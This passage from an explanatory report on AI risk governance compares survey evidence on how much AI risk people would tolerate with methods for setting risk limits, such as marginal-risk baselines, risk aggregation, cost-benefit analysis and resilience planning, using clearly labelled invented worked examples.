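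The experts were much less sure how to justify a number. They gave mild support to borrowing thresholds from other industries, but agreed more strongly (0.82) that these might not apply to AI. They were neutral about Starr's approach. They also preferred expert opinion to public preferences, but this is unsurprising in a survey of experts and is weak evidence about how much weight experts deserve.

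People from companies answered some questions differently from the other respondents, though there were only about 25 of them. Those outside the private sector tended to agree that developers should derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds (0.70), while those in it, who would have to do the calculation, were neutral (−0.08).

The researchers also held a public consultation, open to anyone, from July to October 2024. Its 45 participants were not representative of the public, as several were well-known specialists such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Eight participants recommended setting thresholds through public consultation, and twelve recommended expert assessment. One objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

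Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and that their questions may have implied they are. Some experts raised this point when they discussed the early results in November 2024. According to OECD (2025), they thought a threshold might suit a danger that rises sharply above some value, as with speed limits, but not every danger. Some also wanted to separate the size of a risk, which evidence can help show, from how much of it to tolerate, for which the survey produced no number.

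### Legal advice and a dispute over rent

A concrete use of AI is easier for people to judge than "advanced AI" in general. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 488 Germans in June 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education. Participants read a story about a tenant and a landlord who both use AI to learn their rights. When the two fail to agree, they go to court, where another AI system mediates without a human judge. Participants then listed risks and benefits for each task, consultation and mediation, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

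The average was 3.29 for consultation and 3.28 for mediation, both slightly on the side of the benefits. On average, the public saw little difference between the two tasks, although the researchers class mediation as high-risk and consultation as limited-risk under the EU AI Act. Opinions varied widely around both averages, and some participants said that AI could never replace a judge.

The best predictor of acceptance was whether people thought AI systems were fair. Each extra point on a five-point fairness scale was associated with about 0.3 points more acceptance of either task. Older people, people further to the political right and those with a medium level of education were somewhat more accepting of consultation, and highly educated people were more accepting of mediation. Acceptance did not differ significantly with how much people said they knew about AI, how often they used it,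 or whether they thought German courts were fair. Together, these factors explained only about 11% of the variation in acceptance, so a regulator could not predict a person's tolerance from a short profile.

Participants' explanations are more useful than the averages. Kieslich and colleagues found several trade-offs that people kept returning to:

- AI might be more neutral than a judge, but one side could manipulate it by leaving out facts.
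- Free advice helps people who can't afford a lawyer, but those who are good with computers may gain the most.
- Faster settlements would relieve the courts, but a system that relies on past cases may miss what is unusual about a new one.
- Some wanted no AI at all, while others would accept it if a lawyer checked the advice or a judge made the final decision.

A court could turn some of these into rules that an inspector can check. "A judge must approve every settlement" needs no probability. For wrong advice, the court could set a maximum error rate, as the bank did for its chatbot. The survey would not supply that rate, because a person could agree that "the benefits outweigh the risks" at one error in 100 conversations and also at one in 10,000. The story was also about rent, and people might have answered very differently about custody of a child.

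Kieslich and colleagues think broad agreement on legal AI is unlikely for now, and conclude that courts and advice services should offer it alongside human help. This is sensible when opinion is divided and people can choose for themselves, but it would not work for a model that criminals might use, because their potential victims cannot opt out of the risk.

### Safety or innovation in seven countries

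Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked about rules instead of particular uses. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three each for workplaces, policing and warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied in three ways:

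- whether the purpose was to protect people from harm or to promote innovation
- whether governments or technology firms would write the rules
- whether the rules would be national or international

The computer combined these features at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one changed people's choices. Asking people whether they want "safe AI" would be less informative, since almost everybody would say yes.

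A proposal was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen if its purpose was safety. This figure understates the preference, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. When the purposes differed, respondents chose safety about 60% of the time. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong.

People favoured safety in every country, though the result in China was not statistically significant. Views on who should write the rules varied more. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments, those in Brazil slightly preferred firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international rules.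 People with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs, who probably make most of the decisions about AI, put less weight on safety than others did.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that major powers' policies don't match what citizens want, especially in the United States. The evidence supports this as a claim about priorities, but it can't show how much safety people want, because the questions didn't specify how much "safety" or "innovation" people would get or what they would have to give up for it.

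The same kind of experiment could measure tolerance if the proposals included numbers. Suppose one proposal gives people new models immediately, with a 1% yearly chance of a major cyberattack, and another delays the models by six months and halves that chance. If respondents split evenly, the researchers could infer that a typical person would wait about six months for that reduction. They could then vary the figures to find the point at which people are no longer willing to wait.

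### A public vote with OpenAI in the room

Civil society groups have tried to bring public opinion into companies' decisions. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an American non-profit, asked 1,000 people what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". The sample matched the US population on age, gender, income and region. OpenAI agreed beforehand to consider the results and respond.

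In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants saw two statements at a time, voted for the one they cared about more, and could add their own. The project's staff wrote 92 of the final 136 statements and participants wrote 44, including all of the top five. The top-ranked statement was a warning against relying too much on something people don't understand. The lowest-ranked was a call for getting rid of regulations and letting AI "run wild". Participants cared more about oversight and good governance than about any single danger.

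Six participants then discussed the results with OpenAI. The organisers chose them from the first few volunteers to respond, after short conversations about their interest and availability. One participant compared chatbots to satellite navigation, which she thought had weakened people's memory for places. Such discussions can reveal worries that a vote would miss, but six volunteers can't represent a country.

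CIP drafted six recommendations for companies and used the discussion to get feedback on them. It recommended that companies monitor what happens after release, test for overreliance, show that they enforce their usage policies, share data on how people use their models, explain the technology plainly, and help create lasting forums for public input. OpenAI sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, attended the discussion and agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation. In its written response, OpenAI mostly described work it was already doing, including grants to ten teams studying democratic input to AI, and did not promise to change a threshold or delay a model.

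This gave people more influence than an ordinary opinion poll does, but much less than a vote on a limit would. *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by Citizens Foundation, whose platform hosted the vote, calls the result "a defensible ranking". OpenAI can use a ranking to decide whether to test for overreliance before another risk, but not to decide how many users may believe a false answer before the company must act.

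The organisers also removed statements they considered impossible to act on, such as one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". Removing them made the vote more useful to a company that was going to build AI anyway, but it also excluded the view that the tolerable risk is zero. CIP has since counted Anthropic, Taiwan's digital ministry and the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce as partners, so how it handles such answers could affect more than one company.

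### Asking for a number

Many surveys measure how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged each of 24 kinds of risk more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes, even if people took pragmatic precautions. They put the chance above 10% for five of them, including cyberattacks and the concentration of power. These estimates don't measure how much risk the experts would accept. An expert who thinks a catastrophe is 5% likely may also think that no one should accept a risk above one in a million.

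A survey on risk tolerance would have to ask people for the highest probability they would accept, and their answers could depend on the wording. A 1% chance of disaster each year sounds small, but it amounts to a 39% chance of at least one disaster over 50 years, if each year is independent. Researchers should give people both figures and check whether each person's answers are consistent.

Question wording affected even the OECD experts' answers. They agreed that there should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), but they were neutral (0.02) about having "two tiers", one for each. Some may have wanted more than two, but quoting only one of these results would be misleading.

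When most answers are very small probabilities, a few careless ones can also distort the average. Suppose that 98% of people would accept a one in a million chance, and 2% misread the question and write 50%. The average is then 1%, ten thousand times higher than almost everyone wanted. The median, the answer in the middle, is still one in a million. It may help to express the risk as a number of people instead of a fraction. In a country of 300 million, a yearly risk of death of one in a million means about 300 deaths a year, and one in 10,000 means about 30,000.

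Even a perfect national sample leaves out people who would bear the risk. A model released in California could help someone attack a hospital in Kenya, but an American survey would not include that hospital's patients. Online panels also miss many people who are least comfortable with technology, the group that some German participants expected legal AI to leave behind. And a majority can accept a risk that falls mainly on a minority. If the people who bear a risk should have the final say, as HSE argued about nuclear power, researchers need to recruit extra participants from the most exposed groups and report their answers separately.

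### From many answers to one limit

Suppose that a government avoids all these problems and asks people how much AI may add to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage. (The answers are invented.)

| Highest increase a person would accept | Share of people who give this answer | Share who would accept a limit at this level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 25% | 70% |
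| 1 point | 25% | 45% |
| 5 points | 20% | 20% |

The average answer is about 1.3 points, but only 20% of people would accept a limit that high. The median is 0.1 points, which 70% would accept. If the government required three-quarters of people to accept the limit, it could not allow any increase on the list. If it discarded everyone who answered "none", as CIP's organisers discarded the statement against all AI, the median would rise to 1 point. The government therefore has to choose a rule for combining the answers before it sees them. Otherwise, officials could pick whichever rule gives the limit they prefer.

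The median answer is a reasonable default, because a few extreme answers can't move it far and at least half of the people would accept the result. But it ignores how strongly people feel and doesn't protect a minority that bears most of the risk. People might also change their answers after hearing about the benefits they would give up or the cost of better safeguards. A citizens' panel that spent several weekends with experts and potential victims could test this, and a larger survey could then show whether other people agreed with the panel's reasons.

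A developer would still have to convert the chosen limit into something it can test. In the earlier example with ten criminal groups, safeguards removed 80% of the uplift. With a tolerance of 1 point, a model could raise the chance of success per attempt from 0.20% to 0.71% before safeguards. With a tolerance of 0.1 points, it could raise the chance only to 0.25%. Experts would have to distinguish 0.25% from 0.20%, and current estimates are far too imprecise for that. The developer could instead keep the more capable model, but it would have to build safeguards that removed 98% of the uplift and prove that they did so.

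## How the methods compare and the problems they share

A survey can show how much risk people would accept, but the results affect decisions only if someone turns them into a limit, collects evidence and acts on what it shows. The table compares how the main methods do this.

| Method | Who developed it | Whose harm counts | Unit of the limit | Evidence needed | Who decides | What happens at the limit |
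|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits for a bank's chatbot | Banks, with guidance from supervisors | Customers and the bank | Harmed customers a month, converted to an error rate | Thousands of test conversations | The bank's board | The bank stops using the chatbot or the board's risk committee grants an exception |
| Comparison with human drivers | Waymo, researchers and governments | Everyone on the road | Crashes per million miles, or a careful driver's conduct | Crash records and simulations | The company, and in Britain the government | The company holds back the software or restricts the service |
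| Thresholds derived from risk | GovAI and SaferAI | Society | Probability and severity of harm, converted to a test score | A risk model and expert estimates | Developers now, ideally regulators | Stronger safeguards or a pause |
| Intolerable-risk thresholds | Berkeley researchers | Society | Often uplift, such as 25 percentage points | Trials with and without AI | Developers, with outside advice | No release |
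| Developers' own frameworks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others | Mostly society | A described capability | Capability tests and staff judgement | Company leaders | Safeguards, and sometimes delay |
| Compute thresholds | Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York | Society | Training operations | A calculation | Lawmakers | Extra legal duties |
| Perplexity limits | OpenAI | Society | A text-prediction score | A test on an agreed text | Developers together | No further progress until safeguards are adequate |
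| EU code of practice | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Society | Measurable risk tiers | Tests, a risk model and a safety margin | The company, with review by the AI Office | Safeguards, restriction or withdrawal |
| Surveys and public votes | Academics, the OECD and civil society groups | Society, as respondents see it | Ratings and rankings | A representative sample | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |

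Most of the methods require someone to choose the limit before seeing the test result. They differ most in how directly the test measures harm. Waymo counts injuries directly. The bank needs one short calculation to convert a number of harmed customers into an error rate. SaferAI needs dozens of expert estimates to work out which score on a hacking test corresponds to a billion-dollar cyberattack. Nobody has found a way to convert any amount of harm into a number of training operations.

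Developers have done little to justify the link between their tests and the harm. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on the evidence that their capability thresholds and safeguards together keep risk within a stated tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, and six companies scored 10% or less.

Companies make the decision in most rows, though the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that regulators can help by identifying risks that the law prohibits. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI's risks. They assigned the most responsibility for managing those risks to developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies, so the most vulnerable people depend on limits that others choose.

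*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a paper led by researchers at Oxford, collects questions that none of the methods has settled. Its 29 authors include people from SaferAI, Berkeley and Concordia AI, who helped develop several of the competing methods. For each question, they specify who should work on it and whether the obstacle is missing science, a poor fit with older methods, or a failure to apply existing knowledge, but they don't propose solutions. Several questions affect almost every row of the table.

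### Compared with what?

A developer that measures marginal risk, the risk its model adds, has to choose a baseline. Suppose that criminals have some chance each year of carrying out a billion-dollar cyberattack, and that this chance will be 3.2% if a company releases its new model. (The figures are invented.)

| What criminals could use otherwise | Yearly chance of an attack | Risk the new model adds |
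|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.0% | 1.2 points |
| The company's previous model | 2.8% | 0.4 points |
| The best competitor's model | 3.1% | 0.1 points |

If the company may add one percentage point, its model fails when compared with a world without AI but passes easily when compared with either existing model. *Open Problems* reports that developers use all of these baselines, and that some compare their models with human performance, as Waymo does. Jackson and colleagues say that most developers' frameworks compare a new model with existing AI, and they worry that intolerable risks could gradually come to seem normal.

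If each release may add 10% to its predecessor's risk, ten releases can multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. After 25 releases, the risk can reach almost 11 times its starting level. Citing work by Alaga and Chen, *Open Problems* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic because nobody notices the total rising.

The risk can rise faster if companies compare their new models with each other's. Suppose that five companies each release two models a year. If each company may add 10% to the risk of its own last model, it takes five years to reach 2.6 times the original risk. If each may exceed the risk of the riskiest model on sale by 10%, whoever made it, the industry could reach that level in one year.

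A fixed baseline without AI prevents this drift, but it becomes harder to estimate as time passes. By 2030, the last attacks from before criminals had chatbots will be most of a decade old, and companies will have changed their software and their defences. Researchers will then have to estimate how much crime there would be without AI from data that no longer matches current conditions. Murray and colleagues point out that the risk of people losing control of AI systems doesn't have a baseline in the same sense. This risk would be zero without AI, so all of it counts as added risk.

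### Why marginal risk is still useful

A limit on the total risk would make little sense for a harm that existed before AI. If a government allowed at most a 1% yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack and the chance without AI was already 2%, no company could release even a harmless model. For harms that AI makes worse, Koessler and colleagues therefore usually prefer to limit the increase. Raman and colleagues reject comparisons with every other available model, but they find it useful to compare a model with standard tools such as a web search.

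Koessler and colleagues want developers to state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks, they note, is far worse than a 5% increase in deaths from sharks. In a country where heart attacks killed 100,000 people a year and sharks killed 20, the same percentage would mean 5,000 more deaths in one case and one more death in the other. (These numbers are invented.)

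There is also an argument for comparing a model with its competitors. In the cyberattack example, if the competitor's model stays on sale, withholding the new model lowers the yearly chance of an attack by only 0.1 points. The company's customers would lose a useful product for a very small gain in safety.

But suppose the two companies' models are equally useful to criminals. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would achieve nothing, because criminals would switch to the other one. If both withdrew, though, the chance would fall by more than a percentage point. The argument is even weaker if companies count models their competitors have not yet released. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

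Before a release, a comparison with competitors is useful for showing what one company can achieve by acting alone, but not how much risk the public should bear from the whole industry. For that, a regulator would need a fixed baseline and a limit that covers all companies' models together.

### Adding risks together

Suppose a developer accepts a 0.1% yearly chance of each of five disasters. If the disasters are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5% a year. If ten developers do the same and their risks are independent, the chance rises to about 4.9%. The public would then face a yearly risk of about one in twenty, even though each developer could describe each of its risks as one in a thousand.

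*Open Problems* finds that developers' frameworks concentrate on individual risks and often give no rule for judging the total risk. One reason is that the total depends on how the risks are related. If each of the 24 risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. If either all of them or none of them caused a catastrophe, the chance would be 5%.

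The lower figure isn't necessarily more reassuring. In the example with five disasters, suppose that all five would happen if a criminal group stole the model, and that none could happen otherwise. The yearly chance of any disaster would then be 0.1% instead of 0.5%, but all five would happen together, so the average number per year would be the same. A regulator especially worried about very large accidents, as nuclear regulators are, would consider the combined disaster worse.

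A developer could avoid some of these surprises by setting the total first and dividing it up, as aviation regulators did when they divided one limit among a hundred possible failures. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes such a "risk budget" for AI. It defines risk as expected harm, splits it among the parts of an AI system, and gives each part a limit. Software then keeps re-estimating each part's contribution from how the system behaves in use, because changes in the data, model or setting can change the risk.

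The same method could divide a total risk limit among different dangers. A developer with a total limit of 0.1% might allow 0.06% for cyberattacks and 0.01% for each of four other disasters. But smaller limits take more trials without a failure to check, and for most disasters nobody can run such trials.

### Deaths, money and rights

Harms of different kinds are even harder to add up. Suppose one model causes an average of two deaths and $50 million of damage a year, while another causes no deaths and $80 million of damage. If a regulator values preventing a death at $10 million, the first model does less harm, with a total of $70 million. If the regulator uses $20 million, the first model's total rises to $90 million and the second does less harm. The ranking changes at $15 million, and testing the models can't show which value is right.

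Rights are more difficult because few people would accept a price for them. If a bank's software refuses loans to 10,000 people because of their race, the bank can't justify this by showing that the software prevented a larger amount of fraud. *Open Problems* cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who sees serious conceptual and practical difficulties in translating such harms into the terms of risk management.

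Some organisations score each risk instead of putting a price on it. They might rate its likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. A very unlikely massacre and an almost certain nuisance would then both score 5. *Open Problems* says that scores are easy to compare and combine, but that they can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are.

### Should one unacceptable risk decide the whole?

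If a model stays within its limits for four risks but exceeds its limit for a fifth, the developer has to decide whether the model as a whole is unacceptable. *Open Problems* leaves this question open.

One reason to enforce each limit separately is that a limit protects nobody if a company can make up for exceeding it with good results elsewhere. A model's good record on fraud does not help someone killed by a biological weapon. Some older safety rules, such as GAMAB on French railways, do allow such trade-offs. Trade-offs are fairest when the same people gain and lose, as railway passengers mostly do. With a general-purpose model, the people who gain and those who lose may live in different countries.

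However, a rule that a model fails if it exceeds any single limit can be easy to avoid. Suppose the limit for each risk is 0.1% a year and a model's cyber risk is 0.15%. If the developer lists attacks on hospitals (0.08%) and attacks on banks (0.07%) as separate risks, the model passes without becoming any safer. A model just below the limit on twenty risks would also pass, while one far below the limit on nineteen and slightly above it on one would fail.

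It makes sense to combine a limit on total risk with separate limits for harms that money can't repair, and to have someone other than the developer list the risks. A company that exceeds one limit doesn't necessarily have to abandon the whole product, because it may be able to remove the ability that causes the danger.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Everything so far assumes that somebody can estimate how likely each harm is, but often nobody can do so with confidence. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that managing uncertainty is different from managing risk, and that generative AI therefore needs a different kind of regulation. This argument is too broad, because the bank's chatbot is generative AI and the bank can still count its mistakes. It is much stronger for rare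 disasters and for uses that nobody has planned.

The usual way to weigh an uncertain decision is cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Suppose that a government has to decide what to do with a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The table shows the net benefit of each option in three possible futures, in billions of dollars. (The figures are invented.)

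| Option | Mostly defenders gain | Both sides gain | Mostly criminals gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 10 | 4 | −60 |
| Release to vetted security companies | 6 | 3 | −5 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the best, middle and worst futures have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, releasing the model to everyone is worth an average of $5.0 billion, and releasing it only to vetted companies is worth $4.7 billion. If the probabilities are 65%, 25% and 10%, the averages fall to $1.5 billion and about $4.2 billion. Releasing to vetted companies becomes the better choice when the probability of the worst future passes about 5.5%, and experts would struggle to distinguish 5% from 6%. *Open Problems* describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to decisions like this because it has trouble with effects on the public good and with harms that nobody can measure.

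Planners use robust decision making for climate and disaster risks. They look for an option that does tolerably well in many different futures, and they don't need to agree on how likely each one is. The government might require an option that never loses more than $10 billion and gains at least $2 billion in most futures. Releasing the model to everyone could lose $60 billion, and withholding it gains nothing, so only release to vetted companies qualifies. *Open Problems* notes that the method remains largely untested for frontier AI.

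The government has still chosen a tolerance of $10 billion. Choosing which futures to list also requires a judgement about probability. Suppose the analysts add a future in which criminals steal the model from a vetted company and do $60 billion of damage. No option now meets both requirements. If the analysts leave this future out, they are treating it as too unlikely to matter, but if they include it, it can rule out an option as easily as a future a hundred times more likely.

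The two methods work better together. Analysts can use the stress test to find which future would make an option fail, then ask experts whether the probability of that future is above or below 5.5%, the point at which the decision changes. This is easier than estimating the exact probability, unless most of the experts' estimates are close to 5.5%.

Governments can also address severity separately from likelihood. The US federal government has for years made insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. An insurer can estimate the cost of closing every hospital in a city for a week without knowing how likely this is. The estimate would show whether a developer could pay for the damage, but not whether the risk was tolerable.

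### Preparing for harm instead of predicting it

*A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers* (2026), by three researchers with support from the Montreal AI institute Mila, relies less on prediction. According to the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, the guide advises governments to reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and preserve the capacity to adapt as knowledge improves.

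A hospital could reduce its vulnerability by installing security updates and keeping offline backups. It could limit the spread of an attack by separating its networks, so that criminals who got into the billing system could not reach the systems on the wards. A government that wants to stay able to adapt might prefer developers to offer a powerful new model through their own servers, where they can withdraw it, before letting anyone download it.

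Hospitals can do much of this without knowing how likely an AI-assisted attack is, and backups also help after a fire, a faulty update or an attack by criminals who don't use AI. Preparing early matters because companies are adopting AI quickly. The OECD article reports that the share of firms using it rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. It also says that conclusive evidence may arrive too late to prevent harm. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also gives resilience a critical role. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* says the report calls for stronger critical infrastructure, tools to detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats.

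Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how organisations would coordinate a response if prevention failed. Preparation is underfunded because a few organisations bear the costs while the benefits are spread widely. A developer that paid for hospital backups, for example, would get little in return. Mengesha suggests borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, with advance commitments, shared procedures, and permanent bodies for coordination.

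Regulators can also learn by experiment. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated lists of risks can't reliably predict harms that appear only when people use a system. It describes a shift towards regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a system under supervision. This could work well for legal advice or lending, where the first mistakes would probably be small, but it would be a bad way to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

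### Is there still a tolerance?

These methods depend less on an uncertain probability, but somebody still has to decide how much harm is too much. The supervisor of a sandbox has to decide how many people a trial may harm before it stops, and a government that follows the Mila guide has to decide when hospitals are resilient enough. Suppose that $1 billion of backups would cut the damage in the worst future from $60 billion to $20 billion. On a simple cost-benefit comparison, the backups are worth buying if that future is more than 2.5% likely. A government that decides not to buy them has accepted the risk of the larger loss, even if it never discussed the probability.

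Governments could make this choice openly by setting a limit on recovery time. For example, a health ministry could require every hospital to restore emergency care within 12 hours of losing its computers, whatever the cause. Inspectors could test this by switching off the computers in a planned exercise, and patients could argue about whether 12 hours is too long. The ministry would not need to know how many criminals use AI or how capable the next model will be.

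A recovery limit is much less useful when the harm is irreversible. Better hospitals would save some lives in a pandemic caused by an engineered virus, but could not bring back the people who died before help arrived. If people permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, they might have no chance to recover. For these dangers, governments still have to decide before anyone develops or releases a model how much risk to allow, even if the best available estimate is poor.
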